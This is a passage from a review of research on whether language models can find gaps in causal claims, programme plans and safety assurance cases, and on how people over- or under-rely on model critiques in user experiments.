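A model could also judge causal claims correctly by recognising familiar phrases. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) tried to rule this out in *CausalFlip* with pairs of questions that mention the same events but have opposite answers. One question asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and the answer is no. Its partner asks whether the monsoon season increases both umbrella sales and traffic jams, and the answer is yes. The model sees one question of each pair in training and the other in the test, so copying the answer to the most similar training question would nearly always give the wrong answer.

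Other pairs use the same sentence patterns with the answers reversed, so a model can't succeed by learning that one pattern always means "no". For instance, typing practice does improve typing speed during a city's budget week, but budget week doesn't cause the practice or the speed.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures. These included chains, in which one event affects another only through a third, and colliders, in which two separate causes have a common effect.

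| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Written reasoning and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| Reasoning gradually removed from training | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Training on reasoning helped the model a great deal, while training on answers alone taught it almost nothing useful. When the researchers added the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning in every training example, accuracy fell by an average of 16 percentage points for the model that learned to write out its reasoning, and by 9 points for the model whose training gradually removed the reasoning. The causal relations hadn't changed, so some of the model's success evidently depended on wording. The scores of about 52% on confounders don't show this dependence, because pure copying would have scored near zero. These results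 come from a small model from 2024, so they can't show how today's leading models behave.

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLadder, a widely used program that generates yes-or-no causal questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes which variables affect which and gives some probabilities. Recent models regularly answer over 90% of these questions correctly.

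That score means little. Many questions ask whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely, and comparing the first two probabilities in the question nearly always gives the right answer, even when the question supplies seven. A random forest, a simple statistical method that combines many decision trees, averaged 87% using only surface features of the text. Clarke and colleagues deleted the description of which variables affect which, along with the background conditions. Formal causal reasoning can't determine the answer without that information, yet the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

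Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned these shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can check this. They also found that models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, a test with a similar design. A high CLadder score is therefore poor evidence that a model can reason about causes, though these results don't prove that it can't.

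### Naming a confounder that matters

Many critiques of causal claims rely on proposing a confounder that the author hasn't considered. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial that began in 1965, is an unusually well-studied example. In the placebo group, the death rate was 13.1 percentage points lower among men who took their pills reliably than among those who didn't. A placebo should barely affect survival, so most of this difference must have come from confounders. Adjusting for the variables chosen in 1980 reduced the difference to 9.4 points, and later analyses with better methods reduced it to 2.5.

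Huntington-Klein and Murray (2024), in *Do LLMs Act as Repositories of Causal Knowledge?*, asked three models about variables that experts had accepted or rejected as confounders in this trial. In one of the better results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 80–86% of the accepted variables but also 65–74% of the rejected ones. If half of the candidates were real confounders, a flag from Claude would raise the probability that a variable was a confounder from 50% to only about 54%. For 16.3% of the variables, GPT-4o switched between always and never flagging the variable when the order of the multiple-choice options changed.

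The test was harder than it needed to be. The prompts mentioned only "a certain medication X", not heart disease. In the version used for Claude's result, a variable counted as flagged even if the model described its links to pill-taking and death as non-causal. The list of rejected variables includes cigarettes per day, although smoking is on the experts' list of confounders. Some of Claude's false alarms may therefore have been reasonable, but these problems don't explain GPT-4o's sensitivity to the order of the options.

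Even a real confounder may be too weak to explain a result. Statisticians measure how strong it would have to be with the E-value. If people exposed to the supposed cause are $R$ times as likely to have the outcome, with $R$ above 1, then

$$E = R + \sqrt{R(R-1)}.$$

For a doubled risk, $E$ is about 3.4, so to explain the whole effect, an unmeasured confounder would have to be linked to both the cause and the outcome by risk ratios of about that size each, beyond the factors already adjusted for. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) proposes having models calculate this value and suggest possible confounders. A critic who only says "there may be a confounder" leaves the author to do both.

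*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar standard to the larger dataset from which CausalT3 is drawn. The dataset's 5,147 cases cover ten kinds of trap and eight kinds of sound design, including randomised trials and lotteries. At the intervention level, a model that declines to endorse a claim gets credit only if it identifies the problem and the information that would resolve it, so "more research is needed" earns no credit. For Drug X, a good answer would point out that doctors give the drug to the sickest patients, and would ask how mortality compares between treated and untreated patients who were equally ill.

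## Missing steps in causal chains, programme plans and safety cases

Many arguments are chains of claims, each supporting the next. When an author writes out the whole chain or draws it as a diagram, a missing link should be easier to see than in an essay. But most tests on such chains measure related skills, such as filling in steps or reading a diagram. Only researchers who work on safety arguments have regularly had language models look for weak points.

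### Filling in the steps between a cause and an effect

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda et al., 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on 276 pairs of causes and effects from arguments about climate change on Reddit and X. In one example, someone claims that extra carbon dioxide in the air has made plants grow more worldwide. The models had to list every chain of steps that could lead from each cause to its effect, and they produced about 16,000 chains with about 84,000 links.

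Writing out the steps makes a claim easier to check. The claim that more carbon dioxide increases plant growth, for example, might be split into two steps, from more carbon dioxide to faster photosynthesis and from faster photosynthesis to more growth. The second step holds only if the plants also have enough water and nutrients, a condition missing from the original claim.

However, the models only had to supply steps, and the prompt presented every pair as a real cause and effect. The pairs came from both sides of the climate debate, so some are probably false, but nobody labelled which. The test therefore can't show whether a model would flag a false claim or build a plausible chain to support it.

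The researchers then asked each model "Does X cause Y?" about each of its own links. They treated "yes" answers as a sign of confidence, and the models answered "yes" for most links. This shows that models usually affirm links they have written, but not that the links are real.

When the researchers reversed the links and asked whether Y causes X, the models still answered "yes" about half the time. Some of those answers are reasonable. For example, pollution harms trees, and losing trees can cause soil erosion that pollutes rivers. Nobody checked how many of the reversed links were true.

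Models also sometimes gave different answers to "Does X cause Y?" and "Is Y caused by X?", although the two questions mean the same thing. On two measures of disagreement, where 0 means identical answers and 1 means complete disagreement, the scores were 0.09 to 0.24 for the original links and 0.25 to 0.51 for the reversed ones. A user who doubts a link can ask about it both ways and ignore the model's verdict if the answers differ.

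Allein and colleagues counted a model as passing a chain only if it accepted every link and rejected every reversed link. This rule is strict, because a model that accepts half of all reversed links will pass only one four-link chain in 16 if its answers are independent.

The human evaluation covered 36 chains written by o1. For each of 18 pairs, the researchers picked one chain that most models had passed and one that most had failed. The raters were ten master's and PhD students from a communication faculty, whom the paper calls argumentation experts, and four of them judged each chain. By majority vote, they accepted the links in 27 chains and found 24 coherent. But their agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.084 on the links and 0.035 on coherence. Both figures are barely above chance, so the votes are a poor guide to which chains are sound.

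The students and the models reached the same verdict on half of the chains. That is the agreement expected by chance, because the models had passed half of the chains and the students passed three quarters.

In one of the disputed chains, climate change leads to ocean acidification, which kills shell-forming organisms, disrupts food webs and puts species at risk of extinction. All four students accepted this chain, and nearly all the models failed it. The models may have been right if they rejected the first link, because oceans become more acidic mainly by absorbing carbon dioxide, which also warms the climate. Acidification and warming are therefore two effects of the same cause. But a model also failed the chain if it accepted a single reversed link, so the models may have failed for that reason instead.

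A causal chain can also fail even when each link is plausible. In an example from Allein and colleagues, cold narrows the blood vessels, which raises blood pressure, which causes a stroke, which causes death. Each step can happen, but the small rise in blood pressure from a cold day seldom causes a stroke. A critic who checks the links separately will miss this gap, so the critic also has to check whether each effect is large enough to cause the next one.

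### Theories of change

Charities and governments use similar chains to plan programmes. A theory of change sets out how a programme's activities should lead to its outcomes, usually as a diagram with arrows. Suppose a charity uses a small pilot as the basis for planning free evening classes for adults who struggle to read.

| Arrow in the plan | Evidence in the plan |
|---|---|
| The charity offers classes → adults attend | Attendance registers from the pilot |
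| Adults attend → their reading improves | Reading tests before and after the pilot |
| Their reading improves → they get better jobs | None (unsupported arrow) |
| They get better jobs → their families have more money | National wage statistics |

The third arrow is unsupported because the charity never followed up its pilot students. A critic can see this from the plan alone. The first arrow looks much safer, but it may depend on an unstated assumption that is harder to find. Suppose the pilot took place in a school that looked after the students' children during class, and the new programme has no childcare. The plan then assumes that parents of young children will come anyway. Because nothing in the plan mentions childcare, a critic would have to ask how the pilot differed from the new programme to find this assumption.

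The two gaps also need different remedies. Interviews with former students would test the third arrow, and the charity could deal with the childcare problem by paying for a babysitter.

There seems to be no published controlled test of how well language models criticise theories of change. Researchers could build one by deleting evidence or assumptions from sound plans, and include intact plans to count false alarms. People would also need to judge any reported gaps that aren't in the answer key because, as with unstated premises, several different additions can fill the same gap.

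*T2S-Bench & Structure-of-Thought* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) introduces the nearest existing test, T2S-Bench. It uses 32 types of diagram from published papers, including two types of theory of change, one for health and one for policy. The model reads the text that describes a diagram, without seeing the diagram, and answers multiple-choice questions about it. A question about the literacy plan might be which step would be harmed first if the students' reading didn't improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81.4% of the 500 questions exactly right, while the average for 45 models was 52.1%. Questions about where a fault started or how it spreads were harder, and Gemini got 74.5% of them right.

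In a second test, on 87 texts, models had to reconstruct parts of the diagram. Gemini scored 84.3 out of 100 when it was given all the box names and had to supply the arrows, but 58.1 when it was given the arrows and had to name the boxes.

Both tests treat the published diagram as correct. A model would get full marks for answering that the students' jobs would suffer first, whether or not the plan had any evidence for that arrow. If it added a valid arrow that was missing from the diagram, it would lose points. T2S-Bench therefore measures whether a model can follow a plan. A critic needs that skill, but a model could have it and still miss the childcare problem.

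### Links that don't exist

A model can also make the opposite error and add links that don't exist. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the Asia network, a textbook diagram of how travel and smoking affect lung diseases and their symptoms. For each pair of variables, the model separately estimated how likely it was that a direct causal link existed and how likely it was that none did. If the two estimates were inconsistent or too close together, the researchers counted the answer as uncertain.

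Most of the models had a higher detection rate than precision because they added false links. Few of the possible links in a diagram are real, just as a careful report has few gaps. The Asia network has eight variables and therefore 56 possible directed links, but only eight are real. A model that found all eight and wrongly added 10% of the other 48 would have a precision of about 63%.

Several of the weaker models added an arrow from smoking directly to shortness of breath. In this network, smoking causes shortness of breath through lung disease, so the direct arrow skips a step. A charity makes the same mistake if it draws an arrow straight from reading classes to higher incomes. A model that makes this mistake may be less likely to flag it in someone else's diagram, although Patel and colleagues didn't test this.

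They also changed the usual formulas to take account of uncertain answers:

$$P_{\text{adj}} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + \alpha U_N}, \qquad R_{\text{adj}} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN + \beta U_E}.$$

$TP$ is the number of real links the model found, $FP$ is the number of false links it added, and $FN$ is the number of real links it marked as absent. $U_N$ is the number of uncertain answers it gave about absent links, and $U_E$ is the number it gave about real links. The penalties $\alpha$ and $\beta$ range from 0, which ignores uncertain answers, to 1, which treats them as errors. The final score combines adjusted precision $P_{\text{adj}}$ and adjusted detection rate $R_{\text{adj}}$ in the same way as F1.

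Raising both penalties from 0 to 1 lowered GPT-4o's score by about 0.29 and gpt-oss-20b's by 0.44. The models therefore gave many uncertain answers that their scores without penalties did not reflect. For someone checking a plan, though, "uncertain" is often more useful than a confident guess.

Patel and colleagues conclude that language models consistently identify too many causal links, but the strongest model they tested was an exception. GPT-5.2 scored about 1.00 on every measure, and DeepSeek-R1 was close behind. These scores may partly reflect memory, since the Asia network used in the test is a standard example and was probably in the models' training data. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.29 when it received only the variables' names and 0.84 when it also received descriptions with causal hints, which gave away part of the answer. The test used only one small network, so the results don't show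 how well GPT-5.2 would do on a charity's new plan.

### Safety cases and their defeaters

Safety engineers have long written out their arguments in full. An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe or meets some other essential requirement. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller claims until evidence such as test results supports each one. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) note in *LLMs as Judges* that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

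A defeater is a doubt that would undermine part of such an argument if it were true. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds, which attack different parts of the argument. The table applies them to the claim that a drone's battery has enough charge for an eight-minute flight, using examples adapted from *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025).

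| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Strong wind may drain the battery faster than expected. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The battery monitor may be uncalibrated. |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Two one-minute flights don't show how long the battery will last. |

The undercutting defeater is the clearest example of a gap in reasoning. The other two types are closer to the hazards and faults that engineers already look for in other safety analyses. NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) therefore ask, in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, whether searching for defeaters adds anything to those analyses. They point out that some published defeaters are just failures, such as a loss of power.

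### Matching a model's defeaters to an expert list

Shahandashti and colleagues tested only whether GPT-4 Turbo knew the rules of one notation for assurance cases. They asked it 22 questions, such as what types of defeater exist, and gave its answers an average mark of 1.40, where 1 is totally correct and 5 is incorrect. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers to such questions are in online manuals. Someone can also know what an undercutting defeater is without being able to find one in a real case.

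A 2024 study that shares several authors with the drone taxonomy tested that harder skill with a system called CoDefeater. It used two assurance cases, one for a drone's battery and one for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from damage. Experts had already listed defeaters for both.

In the collider test that Graydon and Lehman describe, a model had to find defeaters for 58 propositions. Human assessors judged whether its answers matched the experts' defeaters completely, partially or not at all. The model completely identified more than half of the experts' defeaters.

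This score is the share of the experts' list that the model detected, so it doesn't show how many of the model's other doubts were worth reading. The collider argument was also public before the models' training ended, so a model might have reproduced defeaters it had already seen. Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on language models and assurance arguments, eight of which described a test of how well the models did. They concluded that none showed an ability that would carry over to full safety arguments. Their slides are from May 2025, so this conclusion doesn't cover newer models.

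### What engineers did with the doubts

Engineers' reactions can provide some of the evidence that matching leaves out. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes a tool for a method in which engineers build confidence in a system by listing doubts, called defeaters, and answering them. Three reviewers rated the 171 defeaters that the tool generated for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. They found that about 52% gave concrete information about what was wrong, where in the argument it was and why it mattered, while about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair.

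In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of its defeaters to their cases. This figure is only a rough guide to precision, because a practitioner might reject a sound defeater that the case already answers, or add a weak one to be careful. The practitioners found the tool especially useful as a check after their own first pass.

About 30% of the defeaters in the study came only from the model and about 23% only from people. If both figures are shares of the same pool, the model found about 77% of it and people found about 70%. Each found many defeaters that the other missed, but the pool can't include any that neither raised.

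Viger argues that false defeaters are relatively harmless because they create false doubt rather than false confidence, so at worst they make engineers too cautious. But engineers have limited time, and if they discard two thirds of a model's doubts, they may start to skim the list and overlook a serious one. A long list of answered doubts can also make a safety case look better tested than it is.

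### When reviewers disagree about a defeater

*Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports how closely two reviewers agreed in rating the 171 defeaters. The reviewers rated each part of a defeater 0 if it was missing or didn't follow the required form, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. One collider defeater, for instance, was that a claim relied entirely on a single system to detect escaping particles. It got a 2 for what was wrong and a 2 for where, but a 1 for why, because it only assumed that the system might fail. The table gives the reviewers' agreement as Cohen's kappa.

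| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it is | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The negative figure makes the reviewers' agreement look worse than it was. The two reviewers gave the same rating to the explanation of why the problem mattered for 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56%. But each gave most defeaters a 2, so they would have agreed on 57% by chance alone. They agreed that most of the explanations were good but not about which ones were weak, so such ratings give little help to an engineer who wants to discard the weak defeaters.

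Rohlinger and colleagues propose automatic ratings as a solution. They trained a program on defeaters that the two reviewers had rated alike, and it reached an average F1 of 0.84. A program can be more consistent than two people, but training it on the cases where they agreed doesn't settle who was right where they disagreed. The ratings also mostly measure how specific a defeater is, so one that describes in detail how a car's infrared sensor might fail could still rate well when the car has no such sensor.

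Yu and colleagues had models review whole assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They turned established review criteria into formal rules and put them in the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, on measures of how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. The models found some real problems but also invented some, and many of their comments were too generic to help. Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still necessary. The three measures don't show what share of real problems the models found, so a coherent and informative review could still have missed the most dangerous gap.

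### Who decides whether a new doubt matters

CoDefeater also produced plausible defeaters that weren't on the experts' lists. Suppose a model adds that the drone's battery may lose capacity in cold weather. This could be the most valuable item on the list if the drone will fly in winter and nobody has tested it in the cold, but it is worthless if the drone flies only in warm weather or another part of the case already covers temperature. A program that compares the doubt with the experts' list will find no match in either situation, so the comparison doesn't show whether the doubt is useful.

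Someone who knows the drone has to decide. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, say that people have to check an assurance case's evidence, assumptions and reasoning, but warn that people make mistakes and tend to favour what they already believe. The engineers who built the drone know the most about its battery, but they also have the most reason to think it works. Yu and colleagues partly address this by having the developer review the case first and a certification authority then decide whether to accept it. The authority can check the developer's judgement only if it can see which doubts the developer dismissed, and why.

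In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for this information. They derived 16 criteria from 46 papers and their own experience. Each card records which claim a defeater attacks, why it matters, who or what raised it, when and where it applies, and how the engineers responded. They demonstrate the form on two systems but don't test whether it helps reviewers or models find more gaps.

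The form discourages empty objections. Gohar and colleagues found several published defeaters that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work." A card also has to explain how the system might fail, which gives a reviewer something to check. In one of their examples, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. According to the card, the drone reacted more than 1.5 seconds late on two of eight test flights, which violated a two-second limit. Without these numbers, a reader could not tell that the card needs the exact delays, because a delay of 1.6 seconds would be within the limit.

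Gohar and colleagues warn that teams could still engage in "defeater hacking", filling a case with minor doubts that are easy to answer and leaving out the serious ones. A model that generates dozens of doubts in a minute could make this easier, even for a team that means well.

Graydon and Lehman add that supervising a model is a different task from searching for defeaters, and that nobody knows how well people supervise one. They suggest that a checklist of common defeaters might help engineers as much as a model does. The seven categories in the drone taxonomy could serve as this checklist. A useful experiment would give some engineers a model and others the checklist, then compare how many real gaps each group found in the same case and how long each group took.

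## People who act on a model's critique

Graydon and Lehman's remark that nobody knows how well people supervise a model applies to authors as well as engineers. An author who gets objections from a model has to judge which are sound. Accepting a false objection is over-reliance, and rejecting a sound one is under-reliance. Few experiments have measured either with critiques of people's own arguments. Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as answering factual questions with a model's help, so it may not carry over fully to authors.

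### Judging a model that is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recruited 192 people online and gave each four difficult two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. People first guessed alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, and could change their answers. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. Its own answers, recorded in advance, were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

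Before the conversation, half of the people also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer. The researchers hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief, in this case that the model was probably right.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before talking to the model | 55% |
| People afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
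| People afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The model helped people, but they would have done slightly better by copying its answers. The group that read both arguments came closer to the model's score but didn't improve significantly more than the other group. Such results are common. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

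People were much less accurate when the model's recorded answer was wrong. They ended up right in 72 of those 192 cases, or 38%, which is worse than guessing at random. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. Some of the people not counted as right were undecided rather than wrong, because an answer counted as correct only if the person gave it a probability above 50%.

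Even the 72 successes overstate how well people caught the model's errors. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one beforehand. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Four people seem to have succeeded by entering the opposite of what they meant.

Reading both arguments helped most when the model was wrong. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the difference was clear, and they saw no matching loss when the model was right. Since the model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the overall difference of 4 percentage points implies a difference of about 16 points on those questions. An author could try the same method by asking the model for the best case that a step has a gap and the best case that it doesn't, before asking for its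 verdict.

### Why one accuracy figure isn't enough

If $p$ is the share of the model's judgements that are right, $u$ is the rate of under-reliance and $o$ is the rate of over-reliance, then

$$\text{share of correct decisions} = p(1-u) + (1-p)(1-o).$$

When the model is usually right, people score higher on this figure by agreeing with the model. Suppose one author accepts every objection from a model. Another checks each objection, accepts five out of six of the right ones and rejects half of the wrong ones.

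| | Accepts everything | Checks each objection |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 100% | 50% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 17% |
| Correct decisions if 75% of objections are right | 75% | 75% |
| Correct decisions if 24% of objections are right | 24% | 58% |

With the more accurate model, the two authors get the same score, so nobody could tell from the scores that one of them had checked anything. In the lower row, which uses the precision from the earlier example of a careful report, false alarms outnumber real gaps, and checking more than doubles the share of correct decisions. Unless an experiment reports both rates, its results with a model that is right 75% of the time are therefore a poor guide to how the same people would handle critiques of polished work.

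*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) measures how often people reject AI-written drafts without errors (under-reliance) and how often they accept drafts with errors (over-reliance).

### Research that confirms the wrong answer

In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up. For a Lojban translation, the list began with the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the answers.

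Like critical questions, these lists were meant to show people where an answer could fail, but they didn't help. People with a list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without one. Experts thought only about 40% of the items on the lists would help a non-expert find the right answer.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in a group that earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that finding support for any claim in an answer made people more confident in its conclusion.

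An author who checks only the facts in a model's objection could accept an objection that is wrong. Suppose a model objects that a study's conclusion fails because the study tested only 20 people and small studies are often unreliable. The author confirms the number and finds several articles on the problems of small studies. Both claims are true, but the objection could still be wrong, because a very large effect can show up clearly in 20 people. The author also has to check whether the two claims show that the study's conclusion fails.

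Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. This comparison is weak because the group was tiny and was recruited separately, but it suggests that seeing the model's answer may hold back some good researchers.

Authors have an advantage over the people in both experiments, who mostly knew little about the subjects. An author usually knows things about the argument that the model doesn't, such as why a premise seemed too obvious to state. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people with a model had beaten both the model alone and unaided people. On the study's factual questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. Those who did well may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers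 to the rest.

### Students judging suggestions about their own writing

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports a classroom trial that tested people's reliance on feedback about their own work. Students on a US data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal that took a position in a debate about teaching and explained how data could test it. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 write eight suggestions for each proposal, with instructions to write four sound ones and four flawed ones.

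Each flawed suggestion had a different fault:

- it cited an invented or misapplied theory, with made-up references;
- it recommended irrelevant data;
- it drew an invalid conclusion from a possible result;
- it told the student to put the main hypothesis after a long background section.

Of the 129 students compared, some only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down their reasons. The last row of the table follows from the other two, because each student saw equal numbers of sound and flawed suggestions.

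| | Decision only | Decision and written reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted suggestions that were sound | 55% | 68% |

On the last row, students who gave no reasons scored little better than the 50% they would have got by accepting every suggestion. Having to give reasons reduced over-reliance considerably without increasing under-reliance. But many of the reasons were superficial, and Tao and colleagues can't say why the requirement worked. It may have made students read the suggestions more slowly.

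Only one of the four faults was an error in logic, so the 65% doesn't measure how often students accept false objections to their reasoning. Some students may have lacked the knowledge to recognise an invented theory. An author is in a similar position when a critique cites a paper the author hasn't read. Half of the trial's suggestions were deliberately bad. Nobody had told the students to be critical, so an author who expects false alarms might do better.

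### When a writer consults the model

Reading a critique too early might also limit the ideas authors come up with on their own. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. Their 393 participants each played a city councillor and wrote an essay explaining whether the city should accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated its water supply. The settlement required the city to drop its lawsuits.

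Participants had seven documents, including a leaked estimate of the cleanup costs, a campaign group's pamphlet and a resolution from the chemical workers' union. Some documents were less trustworthy than others, and one was irrelevant. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. Depending on their group, they could ask a GPT-4o chatbot about the documents during only the first third of that time, only the final third, all of it, or none of it.

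An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on whether a source was trustworthy. It lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. One-sidedness was the difference between the number of arguments for the settlement and the number against it.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Arguments, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes |
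|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 4.56 | 3.79 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 4.42 | 3.34 |
| Final third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 5.25 | 3.42 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 5.12 | 4.41 |

With only 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored higher on their essays than people who got it at the end. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed. None of the score differences between the 30-minute groups was significant on its own, so the evidence for a reversal is that the effect of timing changed significantly with the time available.

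With the extra 20 minutes, people who started without the chatbot also gained more arguments of their own than people who started with it. The number of arguments that didn't appear in the chatbot's replies rose by 2.10 for people who never had it and by 1.80 for people who got it at the end, but by only 0.28 for people who had it at the start and 0.07 for people who had it throughout. Part of this difference comes from how arguments were counted. With 30 minutes, people with constant access saw an average of 6.73 valid arguments in the chatbot's replies, and none of these counted as their own, even if they also thought of them themselves.

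Late access to the chatbot made essays less one-sided. If every argument was either for or against the settlement, 30-minute essays contained an average of about 0.4 arguments for the less favoured side when writers never had the chatbot, about 0.9 when they had late access, and about 0.4 when they had early access. Of the 48 people with late access and 30 minutes, eight had written only arguments against the settlement before the chatbot became available. They then added an average of 2.22 arguments for the settlement, all of which had appeared in the chatbot's replies.

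This supports writing a full draft before asking for a critique, at least when there is time. But the chatbot answered questions and summarised documents, and nobody had set it up as a critic. Scores also depended more on the number of arguments than on their strength, so an essay with one decisive argument would have scored badly. A less one-sided essay isn't always better either, because the evidence sometimes favours one side.

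People with constant access to the chatbot also remembered less of the seven documents. When asked to summarise them from memory after 30 minutes of work, they scored 2.03 out of 7, compared with 2.99 for people who never had access. An author who knows the sources less well will probably find it harder to judge whether an objection misrepresents them.

### Explanations, sources and visible contradictions

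Models usually explain their objections, which might help an author spot a bad objection. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions, all yes-or-no or either-or, with the help of "Theta", an invented AI system. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

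| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, which is what a careful author needs. But agreement with wrong answers was high in every row, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong without help, so someone who agreed with Theta may already have believed the same thing.

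Of the 308 people, 189 clicked on none of the source links they saw. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't. People who click may also be more careful in general, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One said that over two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions probably helped people reject wrong answers, but only three explanations contained one, and those were for different questions from the rest.

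Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with follow-up requests such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 47 attempts, people changed their answer only three times. They became more confident in 19 cases and less confident in eight.

When a model critiques an argument, the passage it criticizes is often the closest thing to a source. If the model quotes that passage, the author can check in seconds whether it makes the claim the model objects to. Asking for a longer explanation may only make the objection more persuasive. This advice is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments was judging objections.

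### Why satisfied users are weak evidence

*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports a survey of researchers who had received a model's feedback on their papers. Of these, 50.3% found it helpful, another 7.1% found it very helpful, and 50.5% said they would use it again. Like the AAAI-26 survey results, these figures don't measure how many of the model's objections were right or how many gaps it missed.

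Suppose a paper has one fatal gap and three small ones, and a model finds only the small ones. The author fixes all three and correctly rates the critique as helpful, but can't mark the model down for missing the fatal gap without knowing about it. The same applies when the model fails to raise a doubt about a causal claim. False objections can also raise the rating if the author believes them. The students in Tao and colleagues' trial who accepted flawed suggestions presumably thought at least some of them were good.

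*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports a trial in which 459 pupils learning English wrote argumentative essays and then revised them. Some got feedback from GPT-3.5, and the others got only an instruction to revise. The feedback improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, but pupils rated it 1.19 standard deviations more useful than the bare instruction. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pupil with feedback revised better than about 58% of the other group, but gave a higher usefulness rating than about 88% of it. Almost any feedback would seem more useful than none, so the higher ratings are weak evidence of its quality.

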